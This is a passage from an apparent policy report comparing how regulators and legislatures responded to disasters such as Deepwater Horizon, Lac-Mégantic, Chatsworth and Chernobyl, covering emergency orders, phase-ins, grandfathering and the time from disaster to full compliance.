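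Operators now had to have an engineer certify the steel casing and cement that line a well, and have an independent expert confirm that the cutting blades could sever any pipe in use. The bureau estimated that the rule would cost $183 million a year. It expected a catastrophic spill about once every 26 years at a cost of $16.3 billion, or roughly $630 million a year. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it made well-control systems about 29 percent more reliable. The bureau found no studies of how much its measures would help, but judged that the benefits would justify the cost.

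The bureau's emergency rule left out one of the most important equipment changes, a second set of cutting blades in case the first failed. Most rigs would need 12 to 18 months to install them, which the bureau thought was too long for an emergency requirement. It promised to start an ordinary rulemaking "promptly".

Interior had by then replaced its old offshore agency, and in 2011 it split the work between two bureaus so that the same officials no longer both leased the seabed and enforced safety. The new safety bureau finalized the interim rule in August 2012 (Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, 2012). It did not propose the broader rule until April 2015 and finished it on 29 April 2016, six years after the explosion. The 2016 rule required the second set of blades, brought ten newer industry standards into the regulations and added real-time monitoring of wells. According to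 the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of the Interior's Final Rule on Offshore Well Control*, it also drew on the findings of the spill investigations. Most of those investigations were unfinished when the 2010 rule came out, so it could not use their findings.

The rule has changed with each administration since. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised the requirements on well design, cementing and monitoring, among others. In 2023 the bureau reversed some of those revisions, saying they had weakened safety. A February 2026 proposal would loosen the rule again, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). For example, it would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer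 (the valve assembly that contains the blades). These changes are modest compared with the swings in EPA's chemical accident rule.

The reorganisation was easier to reverse because it was based on an order from the interior secretary, so undoing it did not require notice-and-comment rulemaking. In July 2026 Secretary Doug Burgum signed another order that put the two bureaus back together (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

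Congress never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety. The House approved a bill on 30 July 2010 by 209 to 193, but the Senate did not vote on it. A 2012 law sent most of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states, which helped pay for restoration, but the law did not change how companies drill.

### Lac-Mégantic: the emergency orders

Late on 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and left it for the night. Firefighters put out a fire on the lead locomotive and shut the engine down. At about one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

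Transport Canada (2013) issued an emergency directive on 23 July, 17 days after the accident. It barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods, and from running such a train with only one crew member. The directive also covered brakes and locked cabs. The department admitted that it did not yet know the cause of the accident, but thought the scale of the disaster justified acting. It also ordered the railways to write new operating rules, because the directive would expire on 31 December. On 1 January 2014 it issued a new directive for companies outside the main railway association, according to The Canadian Press (2014), presumably because the association's members had permanent rules by then.

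The American order followed on 2 August, 27 days after the derailment. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013) argued that the same thing could happen in the United States. The agency's inspectors had recorded nearly 4,950 defects in how railroads secured trains since January 2010, and crude oil shipments had roughly quadrupled, from about 65,600 carloads in 2011 to 257,450 in 2012. The order documented its case for emergency action better than Interior's first moratorium had, and it was much narrower.

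It was also more flexible than Canada's directive. A railroad could still leave a hazardous train unattended if it wrote a plan that identified the place and justified the risk. The agency would check the plans but did not intend to approve them in advance. Crews had to tell a dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set, and a qualified employee had to confirm that this was enough. The US government made only a recommendation on crew size. Railroads had until 1 September 2013 to comply, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Collection Supporting Justification* (2013), which estimated the paperwork at nearly two million hours.

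On 6 August 2015, 25 months after the derailment, the Federal Railroad Administration published *Securement of Unattended Equipment*, a rule that made many of these requirements permanent.

### Lac-Mégantic: tank cars and brakes

Safer parking does not make tank cars less likely to break open once they derail. On 1 May 2015, almost 22 months after the derailment, the US and Canadian governments announced a standard requiring tank cars with thicker steel and protection from heat. New cars had to meet it from October 2015. The American rule required the weakest cars carrying the most volatile liquids to be rebuilt or removed from that service by January 2018, and the last cars it covered by May 2025.

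Congress changed the timetable in December 2015. The deadlines for cars carrying crude oil ran from January 2018 to May 2025, depending on the type of car, and those for ethanol cars ran from 2023 to 2025. The new law also covered cars carrying flammable liquids in smaller shipments and gave many of them until May 2029, almost 16 years after the derailment. Canada used another order in 2016 to remove the oldest type of car from crude oil service that November, more than a year before the American deadline.

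The 2015 rule also required electronically controlled brakes on some long oil trains from 2021 and on other long trains of flammable liquids from 2023. These brakes act on every car almost simultaneously, whereas ordinary air brakes act car by car as the pressure drops along the train. Railroads objected that the equipment was expensive and unreliable. In December 2015 Congress ordered more testing and a new cost-benefit analysis. The Department of Transportation concluded two years later that the costs exceeded the benefits and repealed the requirement in September 2018, before any railroad had to comply.

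### OSHA's temporary standards

OSHA has used its emergency power to issue eleven standards, and courts have blocked five of them entirely and one in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists all eleven.

Five of OSHA's temporary emergency standards from the 1970s survived, wholly or in part, and OSHA replaced each with a permanent standard within a year, though not always within the six months the law allows. In January 1978, for example, OSHA issued an emergency standard on acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical used in plastics, and published the permanent version that October.

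The 1984 decision against OSHA's emergency asbestos standard made the emergency power harder to use. The court rejected OSHA's estimate of deaths and doubted that the standard was necessary. OSHA already had rules requiring respirators, but said it could not enforce them properly without the new limit. The judges replied that this hardly justified using "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal". OSHA published a permanent asbestos standard in June 1986.

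Because an agency must prove that emergency action is necessary, voluntary improvements can also weaken the case for it. OSHA told GAO that diacetyl, a popcorn flavouring, might have met the grave danger test, but that food companies' own changes had made an emergency standard harder to justify.

OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 21 June 2021, about fifteen months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The standard required hospitals and other health care employers to have infection plans, distancing and ventilation. Unions and others sued, but no court blocked it. OSHA withdrew most of it on 27 December because six months had passed and no permanent standard was ready. This was predictable, since OSHA itself estimated that a standard takes 26 to 63 months from proposal to final rule. OSHA stopped trying to write a permanent standard in January 2025.

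A second COVID-19 standard, issued on 5 November 2021, went much further by requiring employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker was vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. It would have affected about 84 million people. A federal appeals court suspended it the next day, and another appeals court let it proceed on 17 December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it again while the lawsuits continued, and OSHA withdrew it on 25 January.

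The Supreme Court's objection, unlike the one in the asbestos case, concerned OSHA's authority. The Court thought Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate dangers at work, and that most workers faced COVID-19 everywhere. OSHA could not have met that objection with more evidence about the virus, whereas Interior reissued its moratorium with better reasons in 20 days.

### Do emergency orders buy time for good law?

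The usual defence of emergency orders is that they protect people while regulators work out a lasting rule. The record on this is mixed.

| Emergency measure | Permanent version | Interval | Protection in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrylonitrile standard, January 1978 | October 1978 | Under 9 months | In force for at least six months |
| Asbestos standard, November 1983 | June 1986 | 2 years 7 months | Blocked by a court |
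| Interim drilling rule, October 2010 | August 2012 | 22 months | In force |
| US railroad order, August 2013 | August 2015 | 2 years | In force |
| Health care COVID-19 standard, June 2021 | None | None | Mostly withdrawn after six months |

The drilling rule and the railroad order did give regulators time to write permanent rules, partly because neither had a fixed expiry date. OSHA's six-month limit on emergency standards made sense when the agency could finish a permanent standard in less than a year. Congress, presidents and the courts have since added steps to ordinary rulemaking, but the limit has stayed the same.

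It is less clear whether the extra time produced better law. The permanent railroad rule largely copied the emergency order, so its main benefit was making the requirements harder to remove. The 2016 well-control rule is a better example of time improving the law, because regulators could use several years of investigation into why the blowout happened.

### Do they relieve the pressure for it?

Emergency orders might also make lasting reform less likely, by reassuring the public that the government has dealt with the problem. The clearest case seems to be Deepwater Horizon, where Interior acted quickly and Congress never passed a safety law. Even there, the House passed its bill while the second moratorium was in force, and there are other plausible reasons why the Senate did not follow. The well had stopped leaking by mid-July, Republicans won the House in November, and Interior could already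 write most of the necessary rules itself. The moratorium may even have hurt the bill by turning attention to the region's jobs, an estimated 150,000 of which depended directly on offshore operations.

Demand for stronger tank cars continued after the railroad orders. At least five more significant rail accidents involving oil spills or fires had occurred in North America by January 2014, according to The Canadian Press, and they kept the issue in the news. A major reform also followed the financial rescues of 2008, although it took 22 months.

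The effect probably depends on what the emergency order does to the industry. A moratorium costs companies money every day, so they have a reason to accept new rules that would end it. Interior's bureau wrote in October 2010 that stricter safety practices would help it allow drilling again, and the industry was already working to adopt them. Once drilling could resume, companies had much less reason to want the remaining rules quickly. The bureau took four and a half years to propose requiring the second set of cutting blades, although it had promised to start promptly. Some of the delay was technical, because the blades required major changes to most rigs, but the bureau had estimated that the work would take no more than 18 months.

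## From enactment to compliance: phase-ins and exemptions for existing equipment

Railroads took twelve years to comply with the law that followed the Chatsworth crash. The statute, enacted on 16 October 2008, required them to install positive train control (PTC), the automatic braking system, and the Federal Railroad Administration published the detailed rule 15 months later. The railroads then spent almost eleven years buying, installing and testing the equipment. Laws that affect existing equipment usually allow for such difficulties through a phase-in, which applies the requirement in steps, or grandfathering, which exempts equipment already in use, either temporarily or permanently.

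### How positive train control works

On lines with signals, lights beside or above the track show the engineer whether to proceed or stop, and safety depends on the engineer seeing and obeying them. About 40 percent of the North American network has no signals, so crews there rely on a dispatcher's instructions.

PTC adds a computer on the locomotive that can override the engineer. The computer receives limits on the train's speed and on where it may go, and it locates the train by satellite or from transponders in the track. If the train is about to exceed either limit, the computer warns the engineer and then applies the brakes. It has to act early because a large freight train can need several miles to stop. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a PTC system could have prevented the Chatsworth crash by alerting the engineer to the red signal and then stopping the train short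 of it.

The law requires PTC to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains passing through a wrongly set switch. These accidents cause few railroad deaths. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) reports that about 95 percent of the people killed in the ten years to February 2016 were trespassers or died at road crossings, and the law does not require PTC to prevent those deaths.

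### Four decades of recommendations

Federal regulators first ordered simpler forms of automatic train control on some lines in 1922. The NTSB took up the subject after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people. In its first recommendation, which sources date to 1969 or 1970, it only asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether automatic control was feasible where passenger trains had to meet other trains. In 1997, after a crash in Maryland, the board recommended requiring PTC on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains. This recommendation, the closest to the eventual law, was eleven years old at the time of Chatsworth.

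The Federal Railroad Administration replied in 1998 that an expensive requirement might force passenger railroads to cut services, which would push travellers onto more dangerous forms of transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs of PTC outweighed the direct safety benefits. The next year it issued standards for railroads that chose to install the system.

Congress was already moving towards requiring positive train control before Chatsworth. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, passed through a wrongly set switch, hit a parked train and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) describes two bills that followed, one passed by the House in 2007 with a deadline at the end of 2014 and a narrower one passed by the Senate on 1 August 2008 with a deadline of 2018. The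 two chambers were negotiating when the Chatsworth trains collided six weeks later, which helps explain how they finished in 34 days. They settled on a deadline of 31 December 2015 and dropped a clause in the House bill that would have let the government grant two-year extensions.

### Why the railroads were late

The law defined what PTC had to prevent but left the design to the railroads. A PTC system has more than 20 major components, and nobody had designed or tested them to work together in this way. Only two companies made the central servers, two made the on-board computers and three made the trackside equipment. One small railroad told GAO that suppliers did not return its calls until a large railroad intervened, and a commuter railroad said some of its costs had tripled.

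American railroads also run trains over each other's track, so a locomotive must be able to communicate with the PTC system of whichever railroad owns the line. One large freight railroad had to work out which of 260 other operators on its track needed the equipment. By the end of 2014 the industry had agreed on 27 of the 34 technical standards for interoperability. Testing then revealed thousands of defects at one small railroad, and two serious faults in the on-board software halted trials on working trains.

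PTC also needs radio frequencies. Some licence holders refused to sell or lease theirs, some asked for terms the railroads considered unfair, and others were in court over who owned the licence. Several commuter railroads still lacked frequencies in July 2015, but the seven largest freight railroads all had what they needed by then, so lack of spectrum is a weak explanation for the freight railroads' remaining delay.

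The railroads had little financial reason to hurry. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated that PTC would cost over $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. The maintenance alone would cost more than nine times the roughly $90 million a year that PTC would save in accident losses. A more advanced version could have saved fuel and let railroads run more trains, but it cost more, and none of the railroads covered by the law was installing it. Commuter railroads relied on public money, which Congress was slow to provide. The FRA requested $825 million to help them for 2015 and received nothing. Federal grants and loans eventually reached about $3.4 billion, according to the FRA.

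But some railroads made much faster progress than others. By July 2015, Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth crash, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives. BNSF had finished 2,389 of its 6,000. Union Pacific had finished none of its 6,532 and Norfolk Southern none of its 3,400, though both had installed some of the radios. These railroads faced different technical problems, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that some also put in less effort.

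### The extension

GAO warned in August 2013 that only one of the four major freight railroads it reviewed expected to meet the 2015 deadline. In September 2015 it reported that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late. The Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension* used these findings to argue for more time. GAO itself recommended that regulators plan how to hold each railroad accountable, whether or not Congress extended the deadline.

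The Federal Railroad Administration could fine a railroad up to $25,000 per violation per day or stop service on a route, but it could hardly stop most of the industry at once. METRO Magazine reported that railroads warned Congress they would probably have to shut down traffic on major routes without an extension. On 29 October 2015, nine weeks before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years if it had installed all its hardware and acquired its radio spectrum by then, and if regulators approved its new schedule.

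The usual objection to distant deadlines is that a company that expects an extension has a reason to wait, and one that complies early spends money that its competitors keep. If enough companies wait, enforcement becomes too disruptive to be a credible threat.

The second deadline worked better. In June 2018 PTC was running on 66 percent of the required freight miles but only 2 percent of the passenger network, yet every railroad finished by the end of 2020. The technology had matured by then, which must have helped. The conditions for an extension probably helped too, because each railroad had to finish specific work by 2018 to qualify, and regulators could refuse one railroad more time without closing the whole network.

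### Crashes during the wait

On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the speed limit, and derailed, killing eight passengers. The NTSB found that radio calls about a nearby train that someone had hit with rocks had distracted the engineer, who had probably lost track of the Amtrak train's location. NTSB chairman Christopher Hart said that with positive train control (PTC) "this entirely preventable tragedy would not have happened", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Engineer's Distraction, Lack of Positive Train Control Technology Cited in Amtrak Crash* (2016). Amtrak had installed PTC on part of its route between Washington and Boston but had not activated it on that section, ENR's *NTSB* reported.

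The Philadelphia crash happened seven months before the original deadline, so it was a consequence of giving railroads seven years to comply, not of the extension. Two later fatal Amtrak crashes, near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, are better evidence against the extension. Both happened about two years after the original deadline, on track where installation was still under way. But keeping that deadline would not have made the equipment ready, and regulators would have had to fine the railroads or stop the trains.

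Cheaper measures could have reduced the danger in the meantime. In December 2013 a commuter train in the Bronx entered a curve with a 30-mile-per-hour limit at 82 and derailed, killing four people. Other railroads in the region already had older signal systems that would have slowed the train. Five days later the Federal Railroad Administration ordered the operator, Metro-North, to add speed control, and to put a second crew member on trains at certain places until the controls were in place. The Coast Guard had a similar opportunity to require interim measures for single-hulled tankers, but mostly did not take it.

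Introducing train control systems too quickly was also risky. After a 2011 train collision in China killed 40 passengers, investigators found that the train control system had not been tested enough.

Some exemptions have outlasted the deadline. Railroads may leave PTC out of passenger terminals where trains travel at no more than 20 miles per hour. In September 2016 a New Jersey Transit train ran past the end of its track in Hoboken, killing one person and injuring more than 100. In 2018 the NTSB accepted that PTC did not suit terminals, partly because trains in tunnels lose satellite signals. In a later report it criticised "obsolete exceptions" for terminals, according to METRO Magazine.

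### Compliance times in the other cases

The table shows the time from the day a statute became law to the day the last regulated party had to comply or, for positive train control, the day the system was fully running. It leaves out the reactor changes after Three Mile Island because most of them came from Nuclear Regulatory Commission letters and orders rather than statutes.

| Law | Requirement | Enactment to full compliance | Main reason for the length |
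| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Proof that older drugs work | Over 64 years, still unfinished | The FDA had to judge each drug, and sales continued while it did |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Double hulls | 24 years 4 months | Owners could keep existing tankers until a set age |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1990 | OSHA's hazard analyses | 6 years 6 months | Few people could do the analyses, so they came due in four yearly steps |
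| Rail Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | PTC | 12 years 2 months | Railroads had to develop and install a new system |
| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Limits on banks' fund investments | Up to 12 years | Banks had extra time to leave funds with assets that were hard to sell |
| Airline safety act, 2010 | Higher certificate for first officers | 3 years | The requirement took effect automatically |
| Airline safety act, 2010 | Pilot records database | 14 years 1 month | The FAA took almost 11 years to finish the rule |
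| Rail provisions, December 2015 | Stronger tank cars | 13 years 5 months, as scheduled | Owners had to rebuild or replace cars already in use |

Positive train control (PTC) and the pilot records database took 12 and 14 years to get from enactment to compliance, for different reasons. Regulators finished the PTC rule in 15 months, but the railroads needed equipment that nobody yet made. The FAA spent most of the pilot records delay writing the rule, so a stricter deadline might have saved years there.

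### Why legislators spare existing equipment

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) lists three common reasons for regulating old equipment less strictly. Building a safety or pollution device into a new plant is often cheaper than adding it to an old one. Changing the rules after someone has paid for a plant can seem unfair. And existing owners have more political influence than future ones. In the 1960s, for example, California's car owners successfully fought a plan to make them fit pollution controls to their cars, while people who had not yet bought a car had no reason to organise.

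According to Hsu (2006), Congress used the first two arguments in 1977, when it required strict pollution controls on new power plants but exempted existing ones. Limited supply is a separate reason, and it is a good reason for a temporary delay, because shipyards could not replace every tanker at once and two companies could not immediately supply computers for more than 20,000 locomotives. The European Union's AI Act also delays some of its requirements.

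Congress usually has agencies approve new products before sale but set standards for old ones only after finding harm. The 1962 drug law used the first method for new drugs and the second for drugs already on sale. A company waiting for approval of a new drug loses money with every month of delay, while a factory waiting for a new workplace standard saves money. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that the main reason for treating new and old products differently is political. He thought that Congress prefers to restrict new products because the people who would have benefited from them don't know what they have lost.

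### What exemptions do to old equipment

An exemption can keep old equipment in use longer, as a simplified version of Stavins's model shows. Suppose a machine earns $10,000 a year and its upkeep costs $1,000 more with each year of age. The owner should scrap it after ten years, when upkeep uses up the earnings. Then suppose a new rule exempts existing machines but makes replacements more expensive. Fewer companies buy replacements, the price of what the machines produce rises, and the old machine earns $12,000 a year. Its owner will keep it for twelve years. If old machines are also dirtier or more dangerous, a stricter rule for new ones can temporarily increase pollution or danger.

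Stavins reports an estimate that stricter US emissions standards for new cars in 1981 reduced sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years and led people to keep their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, though by 1990 they were 4.5 percent lower. For power plants, one study found that regulation increased the average age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. The evidence that exemptions delay replacement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase pollution.

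Exemptions also protect existing companies from competition, since a new entrant has to pay for controls the incumbents avoid. Stavins thinks this is one reason established firms sometimes support strict standards for new plants. PTC created less of this problem because the law covered old and new locomotives alike, but equal treatment can still favour large companies. The equipment cost about $55,000 per locomotive, a small addition to the price of a new $2 million engine but a large one for the $75,000 used engines some small railroads run. The Congressional Research Service knew of no complaints that PTC had shut out competitors.

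A time limit on an exemption removes much of the incentive to keep old equipment running. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness to owners does not justify exemptions without significant limits. They also warn that the incentive grows if owners can modernise an exempt plant without meeting the new standard, because the plant can then run almost indefinitely. The tanker schedule avoided both problems by setting retirement dates that owners could not postpone by partly rebuilding a ship's hull.

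## Why some rules came faster than others

Companies usually took more than a decade to comply fully after a disaster, and among cases with a known date, the slowest took only about twice as long as the fastest. The earlier steps varied much more. The slowest statute, for example, took about 26 times as long as the fastest.

The table gives the number of days from each disaster to four later dates. The thalidomide count starts with the drug's withdrawal in Germany, and the 737 MAX count starts with the first crash. A dash marks a step that did not happen, has no clear date or was not part of the main reform.

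| Disaster | First emergency order | Statute | Main final rule | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | — | 318 | 405 (drug trials) | Over 23,700, unfinished |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | — | 510 (emergency planning) | Over 3,600 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | — | 683 | 2,639 (process safety) | 5,313 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | — | 512 | 1,237 (double-hull design) | 9,414 |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | — | 34 | About 490 (automatic braking) | 4,491 |
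| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | 3 | 674 | 1,912 (Volcker rule) | 5,057 |
| Colgan Air 3407, 2009 | — | 535 | 1,056 (pilot rest) | 5,688 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 38 | No safety law passed | 2,201 (well control) | — |
| Fukushima, 2011 (US response) | 367 | — | 3,073 (backup equipment) | — |
| West, Texas, 2013 | — | — | 1,367 (accident prevention) | 5,136, scheduled |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | 17 | About 880 | 664 (tank cars) | About 5,780, scheduled |
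| 737 MAX, 2018 | 9 | 790 | 751 (return to service) | — |
| Reagan National collision, 2025 | 2 | 677 so far | — | — |
| **Median of completed or scheduled dates** | 9 | 605 | 1,147 | 5,313 |
| **Range** | 2 to 367 | 34 to 880 | 405 to 3,073 | 4,491 to 9,414 |

Full compliance means the last dated deadline in the whole response, which may belong to a different rule from the one in the previous column. The 4-day figure for Three Mile Island is the time to the NRC's first bulletin, which was technically a request, but formal orders followed within weeks.

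The median times from disaster are about nine days for an emergency order, 20 months for a statute, three years for a final rule and 14 and a half years for full compliance. Each column covers a different set of disasters, so the difference between two medians is not the length of a typical stage.

Some of these figures also depend heavily on judgement. Using the Interior Department's interim drilling rule of October 2010 instead of its fuller 2016 rule would cut the median for final rules from 1,147 days to 904. The median for statutes, however, stays the same if the thalidomide count starts with the Washington Post story, or if the Bhopal count ends with the 1990 law on preventing accidents instead of the 1986 law on disclosure.

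The twelve disasters with final rules are not a random sample, which is a bigger problem for estimating the median than their small number. Even if they were a random sample, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere from 510 to 2,201 days (a 96 percent confidence interval).

### A bill already drafted

Congress was already working on a bill before thalidomide, the Exxon Valdez and Chatsworth, and the statutes that followed those disasters were the three fastest in the table. If having a bill under way made no difference, the chance that these three would be the fastest would be 1 in 56. That figure overstates the evidence, because patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, and the Oil Pollution Act was only 23 days faster than the law that followed Colgan Air. But the 1938 drug law, which is not in the table, also fits the pattern.

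The oil spill bill is also the best counterexample. Congress was considering it when the Argo Merchant ran aground in 1976 and when the Amoco Cadiz broke up in 1978, but neither spill led Congress to pass it. A pending bill seems to help only if the disaster is enough to overcome whatever was blocking the bill.

Historian Edward Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) lists several factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones, including earlier work on blocked reforms, the severity of the harm, and "proximity", the extent to which people think a disaster has implications for them. The Amoco Cadiz spill, off the French coast, lacked proximity for Congress.

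### Existing powers and the number of companies

All seven emergency orders in the table came from agencies that already had the necessary powers, and six came within 38 days. The exception is the order that followed Fukushima, which happened abroad.

Whether an agency already had the power to act is a much poorer guide to how quickly it issued a final rule. The three slowest final rules, which followed Fukushima, Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon, came from agencies that could have written them without a new statute. The emergency-planning rule after Three Mile Island and the tank-car rule after Lac-Mégantic didn't need a new statute either, yet both took less than two years. An agency acting on its own authority can start the work early or put it off.

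The number of companies to regulate explains little of the variation in speed. Rules came quickly for the 737 MAX, which had one manufacturer, and slowly for thousands of chemical plants. But the NRC regulated at most a few dozen reactor owners after both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and its main rule took six times as long after Fukushima. The FDA finished its rules on drug trials in 405 days, even though the industry had about 1,300 manufacturers.

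### Ready technology and second disasters

The table shows no link between having a technical fix ready and faster compliance. Double hulls already existed in 1989, but compliance took the longest of the dated cases because Congress let owners keep their old tankers. Automatic train braking took the least time, even though the railroads had to develop much of the equipment.

The effect is clearer among requirements that followed the same disaster. After Three Mile Island, utilities changed procedures within months but needed four years or more to install vents at every reactor. Europe's phase-out of single-hulled tankers was shorter once replacements were widely available, which is also consistent with this effect.

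Regulators have moved faster after a second disaster. OSHA finally proposed its process safety standard within nine months of the Phillips explosion. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The European Union took 26 months to adopt new tanker rules after the Erika spill, but about eight months after the Prestige spill.

The government sometimes loosened safety requirements soon after a disaster. Congress extended the deadline for automatic braking systems less than six months after the Philadelphia derailment, which such a system would have prevented. The EPA published its repeal of chemical safety requirements three weeks after the Port Neches explosions.

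This cause would be hard to test properly even with many more cases, because a slow response leaves more time for another disaster. A simple comparison could therefore make second disasters look like a cause of delay. Comparing what regulators did just before and just after the second disaster avoids some of this problem.

### Deadlines and lawsuits

Agencies missed most of the statutory deadlines in these cases, but they might have taken even longer without the deadlines. OSHA tended to finish its standards faster when Congress or a court set a timetable.

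A deadline probably helps most when missing it has consequences, as it did for the rule on tanker response plans but not for the overdue rule on bankers' pay.

When an agency faces no penalty for missing a deadline, a lawsuit can force it to act. Congress requires EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found that EPA had fallen behind this schedule and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The Chemical Safety Board likewise ignored its duty to write an accident-reporting rule for decades, then published one about a year after a judge ordered it to.

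Companies usually sue after an agency publishes a rule, so their lawsuits have mostly affected whether the rule survived. None of the three slowest final rules in the table was waiting for a court decision. Fear of a lawsuit may still have slowed drafting, since an agency that expects one has good reason to spend longer on its evidence. The dates alone can't show how often this happened.

### Chernobyl

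The fastest international response in these fields followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Radioactive fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them.

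The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this speed possible. It already had nuclear experts, a procedure for drafting agreements, and both the Soviet Union and the Western powers as members. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board ordered the drafting on 21 May, and experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August.

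Member states adopted the conventions on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. The early-warning convention came into force on 27 October (day 184) and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The drafters had a starting point because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984 (*International Atomic Energy Agency*, Szasz, 1986). Hungary's delegate told the conference it was sad that governments had needed a major accident to reach agreement, according to the IAEA's record of the session.

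The duties were also modest. A country whose accident is likely to send dangerous radiation abroad must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, and then give them information that helps protect people. A country asked for help must promptly say whether it can help, but it may decline. Governments could opt out of binding procedures for settling disputes, and the early-warning convention needed the consent of only three countries to take effect.

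Both conventions created legal duties but no penalties, so they are weaker than most of the rules in the table. They also didn't require anyone to make a reactor safer, so 153 days is a poor guide to how quickly governments could agree on safety standards.

An existing agency was not enough by itself to produce binding international rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, but the accident did little harm outside the United States and led to no treaty. After Fukushima, the agency's members endorsed a non-binding action plan.

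### What larger studies have found

Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* examines House votes after five disasters, covering 380 votes on environmental bills between 1973 and 2002. Support for bills tied to the disasters was 5.4 percentage points lower than the same members' support for other environmental bills in the same year.

The data fit Kahn's suggestion that sponsors propose bolder bills after a disaster. Once Kahn allowed for how strongly each sponsor usually supported environmental laws, the gap in votes up to 1998 shrank from 3.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.7. The results also varied widely between disasters. Support was 15 points higher than usual after the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, and 27 points lower after Chernobyl.

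Kahn's figures on public attention may be more useful for explaining delay. The New York Times published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills from 1989 to 1991 than the amount of oil spilled would predict. But its coverage of the disasters Kahn tracked fell to zero within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings during the Congress that began in 1979 and three times during the one that began in 1987. The median final rule in the table took just over three years, so about half of these rules probably came out after most of the public had stopped reading about the disaster.

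The largest historical study, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), is about business misconduct. It used newspapers and legal sources from 26 countries to identify 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations, mostly on accounting and investor protection, between 1800 and 2015. It then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict new regulation, after controlling for the country's recent regulation, wealth and inflation rate.

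Scandals helped predict regulation. Having at least one scandal in each of the previous three years raised the estimated probability of a new regulation by 6 percent. The reverse relationship was stronger, with regulation in each of the previous three years raising the probability of a scandal by 12 percent.

This does not mean that regulation causes fraud. Hail and colleagues suggest that companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules do not cover, that regulators may enforce the rules badly, or that a new rule may turn accepted behaviour into an offence. For example, some companies had treated bribes to foreign officials as a business expense before a 1977 American law made them a crime. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

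Neither relationship was statistically significant after 1970. By then scandals and new regulations were so common that it was hard to tell which came first. Japan had only eight years without a scandal between 1970 and 2015. The data are yearly, so they can show that regulation tends to follow scandals, but not how many days later.

A Duke University project led by Balleisen studied fewer events in more depth. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) presents ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, and focuses more on how governments respond than on whether they do. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists possible responses, including replacing officials, requiring disclosure, tightening standards, raising penalties and reorganising agencies. Balleisen concluded that the process often takes a decade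 or more, which fits the compliance dates in the table better than the statute dates.

### Disasters that led to no rule

In their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant reform. Reform can also happen without a crisis, as with the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

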